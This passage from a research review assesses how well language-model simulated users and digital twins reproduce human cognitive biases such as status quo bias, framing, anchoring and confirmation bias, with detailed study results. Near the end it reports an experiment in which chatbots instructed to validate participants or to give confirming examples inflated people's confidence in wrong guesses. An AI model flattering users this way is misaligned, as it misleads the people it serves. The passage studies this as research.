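Each simulated user, or agent, stood in for one participant. It received that person's demographic details and the real transcript up to the decision, and then chose. The agents did not have to carry on the conversation, so the test covers only the final choice.

Pilli and Nallur tried three prompts. In the first, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. In the second, they told it that it was human and should answer as naturally as in everyday life. In the third, they told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, including status quo bias, and encouraged intuitive and sometimes irrational judgments.

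The main measure of agreement is whether the agents matched people on the presence or absence of a statistically significant bias in six cases (three decisions, each in two kinds of conversation). With either of the first two prompts, GPT-4.1 matched the human result in all six. With the third, it showed a bias in every case, including the investment decision, where people showed none, so people shared only four of its six biases. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini did as well as GPT-4.1 on precision, the share of the agents' biases that people also showed. GPT-5 did worst, with precision of 0, 0.5 and 0.67 for the three prompts.

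The perfect score is weak support for simulators because it doesn't account for the size of the effects. For the job decision after the simple conversation, the published effect was 0.46 in people and 2.78 in GPT-4.1. The score also depends on the doubtful effect sizes above, so a match on investment doesn't mean that people and agents both lacked the bias.

The agents may have had an extreme status quo bias. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, the companion study by the same researchers, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 76% of individual investment decisions when given the full transcript. An agent that always kept the existing investment, and chose the moderate-risk company when there was none, would also score 76% on the human counts. Always choosing the moderate-risk company would score 57%. If GPT-4.1 followed the first rule,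 it had a total status quo bias, which the published formula converted to an effect near zero.

By the same logic, 2.78 on the job decision would mean that nearly every agent chose the same college wherever it started, and so showed no status quo bias. But GPT-4.1 also scored about 2.77 on investment when told to be biased, and it would be odd if that instruction made it ignore the status quo. The agents' effect sizes may have been calculated differently from the human ones.

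Predictions of individual choices look respectable but add little. GPT-4.1's best score over all three decisions was 0.685. A rule that gave the majority human choice in each condition, knowing nothing about the person, would be right about 70% of the time. Replacing the participants' replies with random text lowered the model's score only slightly, so it was hardly using what they had said. (Whether richer data about a person helps is a question for digital twins.)

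### Whether simulators follow the effect of mental load

The companion study adds 548 participants and three framing problems, in which the wording changes but the options don't. In the first, participants choose between rescuing 25 of 100 people trapped in a tunnel for certain and a one-in-four chance of rescuing all of them. The outcomes are described as either lives saved or lives lost. The second gives the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. In the third, participants choose between public transport and a car, with or without a message about sustainability.

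The published effects for people and GPT-4.1 follow, again with the simple conversation first. The last three rows have the problem described above.

| Problem | People | Minimal prompt | Told to answer naturally | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | 0.21 / 0.73 | 1.77 / 2.45 | 1.25 / 2.30 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Restaurant distance | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.12 | 1.17 / 0.93 |
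| Public transport | 0.23 / 0.57 | 2.22 / 1.98 | 2.09 / 1.82 | 0.35 / 0.74 |
| Budget | 0.78 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.60 | 2.78 / 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 2.77 / 2.76 |
| College job | 0.46 / 0.58 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.19 / 2.63 |

In people, the complex conversation appeared to strengthen the framing effect in the tunnel and transport problems. The study reports both increases as significant, but its confidence intervals are only about half as wide as the sample sizes imply. With intervals of the right width, neither increase is significant (p is about 0.08 for the tunnel problem and about 0.25 for the transport problem). The human pattern that simulators are supposed to match is therefore uncertain.

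GPT-4.1 followed the human direction on the tunnel problem with every prompt. On the transport problem, its effect fell under load with the first two prompts and rose only when the prompt named the bias. The study also ranks all six problems by how much load changed the effect, and correlates the human ranking with each model's. The highest correlation was 0.77, for GPT-4.1 when told to be biased, and the same model scored 0.60 with the other two prompts. GPT-5 with the minimal prompt scored −0.77, close to the reverse of the human order. But a correlation over six problems is very noisy, and the study calculated 21 of them, for seven models and three prompts. Chance alone would produce one or two as large as 0.77 in either direction, so it is still unknown whether any of these models tracks the effect of mental load.

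A prompt doesn't have to name a bias to produce one. Given only the text of the problem, with no persona or conversation, GPT-4.1 matched the human results on whether a bias was present in 75% of cases, the same as with the two neutral prompts. Agreement fell to 58% when the prompt told it to be biased. The instruction also changed the effect sizes unpredictably, lowering the transport effect from more than 2 to nearly the human level and raising the budget effect almost to the maximum. Designers can't assume that such an instruction will bring a simulator closer to people, or even strengthen the bias. The success with neutral prompts is also limited evidence, because the models may have memorised these well-known problems.

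### The wider replication record

Replications of many experiments at once give better evidence that simulators get the direction of average effects right. Zhang and colleagues ran their nine operations-management experiments on 11 models, with prompts that gave the original instructions and did not hint at the expected bias. They counted an experiment as replicated only if every hypothesis came out in the right direction with p below 0.01. The two largest Qwen models replicated seven of the nine, GPT-4 replicated six, and the smallest Llama model replicated one.

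Large errors can still pass this standard. In one experiment, people forecast demand from past data, and the researchers measured how strongly they reacted to their latest error. The ideal reaction was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People overreacted in the stable market (0.59) and slightly underreacted in the unstable one (0.89). GPT-4 scored 0.16 in the stable market and 0.33 in the unstable one. It erred in the same direction as people in both markets, so the experiment counts as replicated, but its underreaction in the unstable market was about 12 times as large as people's.

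The models did worst when they had to draw conclusions from other people's behaviour. In a queueing experiment, buyers decided in turn whether to order a product with a delivery delay. If some earlier buyers might know the product's quality, a short wait suggests poor quality, like an empty restaurant, and a long wait suggests good quality. No model reproduced both effects. When informed buyers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 12%, but it avoided long waits regardless. Qwen-32B's purchases at a three-week wait rose from 1% to 51%, but it bought almost every time when the wait was short. A simulated user has to make similar inferences when an assistant hesitates or changes its answer.

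Psychology experiments show a similar division. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who ran dozens of published experiments on GPT-4. The model reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on another factor. Examples of interactions would be mental load changing the strength of a framing effect, or a bias weakening when an assistant objects. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and it sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. Because inflated effects reach significance more easily, the 73% to 81% may overstate how well the model reproduces human results.

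### Why simulated effects come out too large

Too little variation among simulated users can by itself inflate an effect. Suppose 70% of people choose an option when it is the status quo and 30% when it isn't, which gives an h of 0.82. If every simulated user gives the most likely human answer, the shares become 100% and 0%, and h rises to 3.14. The simulator matches the majority in both conditions but exaggerates the effect almost fourfold. Pilli and Nallur set their models to give the most probable answer each time, which makes this exaggeration more likely.

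Similarly, for numerical answers, researchers usually divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, so halving the spread doubles the standardised effect even if both averages are correct. In four of the nine experiments, Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the distance between Llama 70B's distribution and the human one to the wrong spread. Spread can't be the whole explanation, because some models' averages also shift too much or too little.

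### What newer models achieve

At least one model has reproduced a human effect without inflating it. Hoq and Weninger compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for a small Llama model. GPT-5.2 also came close on political loyalty. The gap between its ratings of headlines from its persona's own side and from the other side was 86% of the human gap. This is one of the best matches on record, though it covers a single experiment.

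A broader test gives much weaker results. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 human studies and tested 45 hypotheses that later human research supports, including classic work on framing and anchoring. They ran 10 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, with four kinds of persona prompt. One score estimates the probability that people and agents support the same conclusion about an effect. In its simplest form it is

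agreement = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a),

where π_h and π_a are the probabilities that the effect exists, given the human and the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 80% likely, even an agent population that shows it with certainty scores only 0.8, so the score is not a simple replication rate. Overall scores ran from 0.36 to 0.59. A second score, for the size of effects, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when simulated and human effects are unrelated. Its highest value was 0.29.

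More detailed personas did not reliably help. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory for each participant raised its agreement on individual judgment from 0.50 to 0.67 but cut its agreement on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. Most of the models in this benchmark were small or cheap, and stronger ones may do better. However, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, which suggests that capability alone doesn't guarantee better agreement, although that comparison is subject to the same problems with the effect sizes.

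### Optimists and sceptics

Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about simulations. They cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 preregistered experiments on representative American samples, and report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects after adjustment for measurement error. They argue that the remaining problems, including uniform answers, excessive agreeableness and poor performance in unfamiliar situations, are tractable. Most studies have used only a few of the available remedies, such as including long interviews in the prompt or training on data from human experiments. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory work, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm.

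The record supports much of this. Larger models generally replicated more of the operations experiments, and simulated effects are usually in the right direction. A simulator that doubled every effect would still rank interventions correctly, and researchers could correct it by halving its estimates. But if the 91% figure is a correlation, it is weak evidence that the simulated effects are the right size, because doubling every effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

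Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models generalise to similar-looking text, even though it can mean something quite different. They took 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. For example, they changed a description of cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" so that it read "to shave him". People's average rating of that act rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 acts, the correlation between human and model ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64. Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

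The original correlations are less impressive than they look, because people rated nearly all the original acts as clearly good or clearly bad. Just labelling each act good or bad would correlate with their average ratings at about 0.99. The rewording produced more ambiguous cases, which are a better test of whether a model's judgments match people's. The models were already old in 2025, and newer ones would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. But avoiding these errors would not show that models respond like people to other unfamiliar material.

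Schröder and colleagues also accept language models for pilot testing, but they reject simulated answers as a study's primary data and want researchers to validate models against people in every new application. They cite an objection by Harding and colleagues that if a simulation always needs human data to confirm it, researchers might as well use the human data. The optimists' best reply is that one validation could cover many later simulations, but that works only if a simulator's errors stay much the same from one task to the next. So far they don't. The same instruction or persona can bring one effect closer to the human result and push another further away. For now, a simulator's average effects are better evidence of a bias's direction than of its size, and they are weak evidence of how the bias will change when the conversation changes.

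## Digital twins and the spread of bias between individuals

Most of the experiments described so far compare averages. Digital twins let researchers compare individuals, because each twin can answer the same questions as the person it simulates. The twins in the largest studies only answer surveys, so these studies test what simulated users would choose, not how they would talk.

### How Twin-2K-500 was built

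*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins of 2,058 Americans. In early 2025, a sample chosen to match the US population on age, sex and ethnicity answered 500 questions over three sessions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They also included 16 classic experiments on heuristics and biases, and 40 decisions about whether to buy products at random prices. A fourth session about two weeks later repeated the experiments and purchase decisions, keeping each person in the same experimental condition.

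To create each twin, Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the person's questions and answers from the first three sessions, leaving out the experiments and purchases. The model then answered the missing questions as that person. On a yes-or-no question, the twin's accuracy is 1 if it matches the person and 0 if it doesn't. For numerical answers, the formula is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers.

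The digital twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached 88% of human retest consistency. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of retest consistency, so the twins covered only 56% of the gap between random guessing and human retest accuracy. Eleven other set-ups, including larger models, summarised personas and fine-tuning, scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

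### Why the typical answer scores so well

Suppose five people rate a statement 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers change by one point on average when they rate it again. One simulator gives everyone a 4. Another gives the same five answers as the humans but assigns them to people at random.

| | Average error | Accuracy | Share of retest consistency | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
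| The same people, asked again | 1.0 | 83% | 100% | Human |
| Everyone gets a 4 | 1.2 | 80% | 96% | None |
| Human answers, assigned at random | 1.6 | 73% | 88% | Human |

The simulator with no disagreement scores higher on this kind of accuracy than the one with the correct distribution. Maximising this accuracy may therefore remove a simulator's spread.

The correlation between twins and people on a single question is a better check on whether a twin reflects its own person. It is high when people who give higher answers have twins that do too, and it can't be calculated if every twin answers 4. But it ignores errors that affect everyone equally. If two people rate themselves 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 correlate perfectly with them, even though both answers are one point too high.

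### The bias tasks one by one

People showed the expected effect in 10 of the 11 experiments that compared separate groups, and the twins fully reproduced six of these. The six include the framing effect and the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "feminist bank teller" as a more probable description of someone than "bank teller". They also include myside bias, which was tested by asking some Americans about banning a German car from the US and others about banning an American car from Germany. As in the replications described earlier, "reproduced" refers to the direction of an effect, not its size.

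Elsewhere the twins often behaved quite differently from their people:

| Task | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: height of the tallest redwood | Followed the anchor | Followed the anchor |
| Anchoring: African countries in the UN | Followed the anchor | 98.8% gave the correct answer, 54 |
| Outcome bias: judging a doctor's decision to operate | Judged it more kindly if the operation succeeded | Approved of it either way |
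| Sunk cost: number of later purchases | Bought more after a sunk cost | Showed the reverse effect |
| Allais problem: a safer or a riskier lottery | Split, with choices that depended on the version | All chose the safer lottery |
| Omission bias: a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk | About 45% refused the vaccine | 4% refused |
| Probability matching: repeated guesses between two outcomes | About 30% used the best strategy | All used the best strategy |

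The anchoring results show the same all-or-nothing pattern that Bose found in gpt-oss-120B, even though each twin had hundreds of answers from a real person to draw on.

Most of these experiments, like the standard anchoring test, can't show how biased any one person is. The vaccine and guessing tasks are more informative because a single person's choices can be biased or unbiased. In both tasks, nearly all the twins made the same choices, while people's choices varied. The total variation distance between people's and twins' decisions to accept or refuse the vaccine is 0.41.

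### The same people in 19 new studies

The original test compared the twins only with random guessing, and it used famous experiments that were probably in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, addressed both weaknesses by inviting the same participants back for 19 preregistered studies, many of them newly designed, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and measured 164 outcomes. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and their prompts now included all of the person's earlier answers, including those from the bias experiments.

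| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers (the full twin) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost nine-tenths of the twins' gain in accuracy over random answers came from the model alone, with no information about the person. The personal data did more for the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The model with no personal data correlates slightly with people because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

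The interview-based twins with 85% relative accuracy had a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Almost everyone gives high ratings on some questions, so a simulator can get a high correlation across questions just by giving the typical answer to each one.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from its own person's answer by 25% of the scale, but from the answer the model gave with no personal data by only 18%. This comparison makes the twins look a little less accurate than they are, because people's answers contain random variation that no twin could predict. But a faithful simulator's answers would also vary randomly, so this doesn't justify the twins' narrower spread.

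The weak correlations are partly due to the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model, XGBoost, on the same personal information plus other participants' answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with training data from 650 people. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and preferences are evidently of little help in predicting how they will respond to a new study. The twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, even though the twins had seen no answers to the new questions.

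Changing the model didn't help. Peng and colleagues tried models including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Models released since then might do better.

The study sorts the twins' errors into five distortions. Insufficient individuation means that the twins' answers vary less from person to person than the real people's answers do. Stereotyping means relying too much on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to the demographics-only personas' answers (13% of the scale away) than to the people's own answers. Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for some groups, particularly people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

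Ideological bias is the fourth distortion. The twins described other people as fairer and more trustworthy than their human counterparts did. They were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring and described targeted advertising as less invasive of privacy. A simulated user with these attitudes might well trust an AI assistant more readily than the person it represents, although none of the studies tested this in conversation. The last distortion, hyper-rationality, matters most for simulating biases and is discussed below.

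### Groups too far apart, people too close together

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins in public opinion research and published similarly negative results in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter on accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that twins tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The survey company Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, also concluded that twins can't replace them. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports its four experiments with popular industry methods.

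Exaggerated differences between groups can hide a loss of disagreement within them. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other say yes. If 95% of the first group's digital twins and 5% of the second's say yes, the overall share is still half and the overall spread is unchanged, but the minority within each group has shrunk from 30% to 5%.

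The same thing could happen with a bias such as anchoring. A simulator might make nearly every persona with little education anchor strongly and nearly every persona with a degree resist, and still match the overall distribution. An assistant tested on these personas would then appear to affect only one group, when in reality both groups include people who anchor strongly and people who resist. Researchers therefore need to compare the spread within groups as well as the total spread.

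### Simulators that reason better than the people they play

A simulated user that never makes mistakes is of little use for testing how an assistant responds to mistakes. The twins in the new studies tended to show perfect knowledge when a question had a correct answer. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. The twins reasoned better than the people they simulated, even though their prompts included each person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, including the wrong ones.

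The twins behaved more like people in a classic test of default effects, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, than in a new one. They showed a strong effect in the classic test and none in the new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had absorbed the published result, and Bose's experiments with named and unnamed tasks also suggest this. Such differences between tests make a simulator's biases hard to predict. When 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, predicted the results of five of the experiments, the human effect fell within the margin of error of their predictions in all five, while the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

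*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested how far richer personas can restore human mistakes. It used a European survey of people over 50 to build two simulated people for each respondent from France, Germany or Spain. One was based on seven demographic facts, and the other also included the respondent's other survey answers, about 175 in all. Both ran on Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model, because the survey's privacy rules excluded cloud services.

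One question was how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. The demographic agents gave the correct answer, €2,420, nearly every time. Their total variation distance from people's answers was 0.58, which implies only about 42% of real respondents got it right. The survey-anchored agents made more mistakes and reduced the distance to 0.37, but they were still more accurate than people.

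A simulator can be too rational in two ways, which call for different remedies. In one, it can't keep the correct answer from influencing its simulated responses, as seems to have happened with the African countries question.

Alternatively, the simulator may only be giving the most likely human answer too consistently. Most people accepted the vaccine, so a simulator that always chose the majority answer would accept it every time. The guessing task may work the same way. Suppose red comes up more often than green, and someone guesses red in seven rounds out of ten. A twin that gives this person's most likely guess every round will always choose red, which is the best strategy. It will look more rational than the person without having reasoned any better. In these tasks, the excess rationality could therefore be another result of answers that vary too little.

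### Why the spread disappears

Preference training is one probable cause. After its initial training on text, a language model usually goes through further training that makes it follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, measured the effect of this training on simulations of how groups of people answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to opinion polls, and scores a model by

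S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split)),

where TV is the total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than an even split over all the options scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of 45 models from 2025 or earlier, with 40.8.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after the further training. The training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. An entropy of 0 means everyone agrees, and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. People split 55 to 45 on the vaccine, which is well inside the range where the training lowers the score.

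Their explanation is that the two kinds of training penalise different errors. Initial training heavily penalises a model for treating something that people do write as impossible, so the model learns to cover the variety in the text. Preference training penalises answers that score badly but doesn't require the model to produce every answer that scores well. A standard formula for the ideal result of such training shows how strong the effect can be:

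(share of A / share of B) after = (share of A / share of B) before × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a model originally answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward for A is higher by twice β, the share of A rises to 92%. The people the model is supposed to simulate are still split 60 to 40.

The training also improves instruction-following, which outweighs this loss on average. Hu and colleagues estimate that this improvement adds about 6.5 points to the score and that reduced variety subtracts about 1.7. Some of the difference may come from the method, because they read the original models' answers from the probabilities of each option but asked the trained models to state percentages. Models answering in role could easily lose more spread than this, given the gap between stated and in-role answers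 described earlier.

Always choosing the most likely answer also reduces the spread of answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. At temperature 0, a model that gives A a 60% probability answers A every time. At 0.7, it answers A about 64% of the time, much closer to the original 60%. The main runs with the original Twin-2K-500 data used temperature 0, which may account for some of their near-unanimous answers. Temperature 0 can't be the main cause in the follow-up, which used 0.7 and still found too little variation on 94% of outcomes.

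Raising the temperature adds variation to each twin's answers that is unrelated to the person the twin simulates. The best correlation in the follow-up, 0.232, came from setting the temperature to 0. A higher temperature may therefore make a simulated population look more varied but make each twin slightly less like the person it simulates.

Thin personas are another possible explanation, and the evidence on them is mixed. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers got worse when the personas left out party and ideology. In the European survey, people's expectations of working full-time after 63 clustered at the low and high ends, while the demographic agents' answers clustered in the middle. The survey-anchored agents came much closer to reproducing the two human clusters. Across 15 questions, richer personas reduced the average total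 variation distance from 0.42 to 0.28.

The twins in the new studies had even richer personas and still varied too little. The most likely reason for the difference is that Garzón and colleagues removed only the question they were asking and left closely related ones in the prompt. Someone's answers about their job and health help predict whether they expect to work after 63 much more than general personality scores help predict their responses in a new study on hiring algorithms. More detail in a persona probably restores spread only when it is relevant to the behaviour being simulated, so a simulated user meant to show a particular bias would need information about that bias or something close to it.

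Some of the loss may also come from asking any model for its best guess about a person. If a profile predicts people's answers with a correlation of r, the guesses with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation r times that of the real answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses would show a fifth of the human spread. In the European study, a random forest, another conventional machine-learning method, predicted individual expectations of working after age 63 better than the survey-anchored language model agents did, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.28. But its distribution was much further from the human one, with a total variation distance of 0.60 against 0.33. Guesses close to the average are the right choice for predicting what one person will do, but a population of simulated users also needs the variation that the profiles can't predict.

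## Confirmation bias: testing a belief and defending it

Confirmation bias can affect a whole conversation, whereas anchoring and status quo bias show up in a single answer. A person who believes something has to decide what to check, how to interpret the results and how to reply when someone disagrees. Someone convinced that coffee ruins their sleep might keep notes only on the nights after an espresso, which is a biased choice of tests. They might dismiss a good night after coffee as a fluke, which is biased weighing of evidence, or argue with an assistant that calls the link weak, which is defending a stated view. A simulated user can reproduce one of these behaviors accurately and get the others wrong.

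These behaviours are only loosely connected in people too. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, found that biases in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it correlated too weakly to support one general trait. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, found, though, that a common factor partly explains people's scores in several classic hypothesis-testing experiments. The preprint, *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, describes 200 participants and nine tasks. This is some evidence of a lasting personal tendency, which the anchoring data don't provide, so a persona who habitually looks for confirmation is easier to justify. But a single "stubbornness" setting that controlled how a simulated user searches, reads and argues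 would tie together behaviours that are largely separate in real people.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The classic test of how people check their beliefs is a number game that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter shows a participant the numbers 2-4-6 and says they fit a hidden rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, writing down the reason for each, and the experimenter says whether each set fits. The participant can announce a rule at any time. If it is wrong, the game continues until the participant finds the rule, gives up or reaches the 45-minute time limit.

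The hidden rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increasing by 2", and try sets like 8-10-12 and 20-22-24. The experimenter says yes each time, and the participant grows more confident. But every set that increases by 2 also fits the true rule, so these tests can never reveal the mistake. A set that breaks the participant's own rule, such as 2-4-7, would reveal it.

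Wason compared the number of tests that contradicted a participant's current guess with the number that fitted it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of his 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it in the end. The six who were right first time averaged 1.79 disconfirming tests for each confirming one, while the others averaged 0.24.

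Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to treating this as a general flaw in reasoning. They said participants were using a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where they expect a yes. Whether the strategy works depends on how the guess relates to the truth, as the table shows for someone who guesses "increasing by 2".

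| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | No |

Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that positive tests were useless. When the guess is broader than the rule, only positive tests can show that it is wrong. Positive tests are also efficient when the target is rare. For example, someone who suspects that shellfish gives them hives will learn more from eating prawns once than from eating other foods for a month.

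A faithful simulated user should therefore mostly test cases where it expects a yes, as people do. Refusing to accept a no is a different behavior, and a prompt containing only "you have confirmation bias" doesn't specify which of the two to simulate.

### What people choose to read

The largest body of data on how people choose evidence comes from experiments on selective exposure. Participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, typically half supporting it and half opposing it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled this research and found a moderate preference for supporting material, of 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). Frimer (2017) cites a larger figure from the same analysis for political issues, d = 0.46. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are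 willing to look at the other side close to one time in three. A simulated user that never asks for the opposing case is therefore more biased than most people.

The preference was stronger when people held their view with conviction, when the issue touched their values, and when someone had challenged their view just before they chose. It reversed when the opposing material was useful for a current goal, as it might be for someone preparing for a debate.

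Commitment to a view strengthens the preference for supporting material, but confidence in the view weakens it, presumably because confident people expect to be able to answer objections. Hart and colleagues note that commitment and confidence often occur together in practice. Persona descriptions can easily fail to distinguish them. A persona who is "completely sure that coffee ruins their sleep" could be either committed or confident, and a model has to infer which one the designer meant.

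### People looking for a rule with a chatbot

People using an assistant often select evidence by how they word a question, and rarely from a list with half the titles on each side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Leung and Urminsky showing that people tend to search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and don't notice that this narrows what they find. An assistant can narrow the evidence further by choosing examples that fit the user's belief.

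Batista and Griffiths measured this second effect with 557 people and a modified 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then presented a new sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Participants never proposed sequences themselves. The experiment used five versions of the chatbot, and the table shows four of them.

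| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Ran the game with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically but none about which sequences to give. 11.8% of its participants found the rule.

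The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one designed to confirm every guess. Random numbers led to discovery about five times as often. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance, but the difference in confidence is far too large to be. Random numbers probably beat the disconfirming sequences because they ruled out several guesses at once. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", the disconfirming chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still fits "even numbers going up in equal steps".

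The large fall in confidence is harder to interpret. If the 29.5% who found the rule had stayed as confident as they were at the start, everyone else would have had to drop by about 80 points on average. So some of the people who gave the right answer were probably quite unsure of it. Dropouts may also have affected this group, since 16.1% never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group.

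Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would also become more confident if they wrongly assumed that the chatbot picked its examples independently of their guess. The rise in confidence therefore doesn't show that people weighed the evidence badly. Suppose someone is torn between "even numbers increasing by 2" and "any even numbers", with all numbers between 1 and 100. Only 48 sequences fit the narrow rule, while 125,000 fit the broad one. If the chatbot draws at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule, so a rational person should become almost certain of the narrow rule after one example.

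This makes the experiment a useful human baseline for sensitivity. A good simulated user should gain a little confidence with an ordinary chatbot and lose a lot when the examples are random. Batista and Griffiths tested only people, so we don't yet know whether any simulator does this.

### Language models looking for a rule

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a task much closer to Wason's original. Each game began by showing the model three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fitted the hidden rule. A judge model decided whether each guess was right, and another model translated the guess into a short program to check whether the proposed numbers fitted it. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning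 before each answer, and ran 80 games for each of the resulting 11 set-ups.

In every set-up, the model proposed more confirming than disconfirming tests. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the model found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, depending on the set-up. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Games solved | Disconfirming tests per confirming test |
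|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73% | 0.66 |

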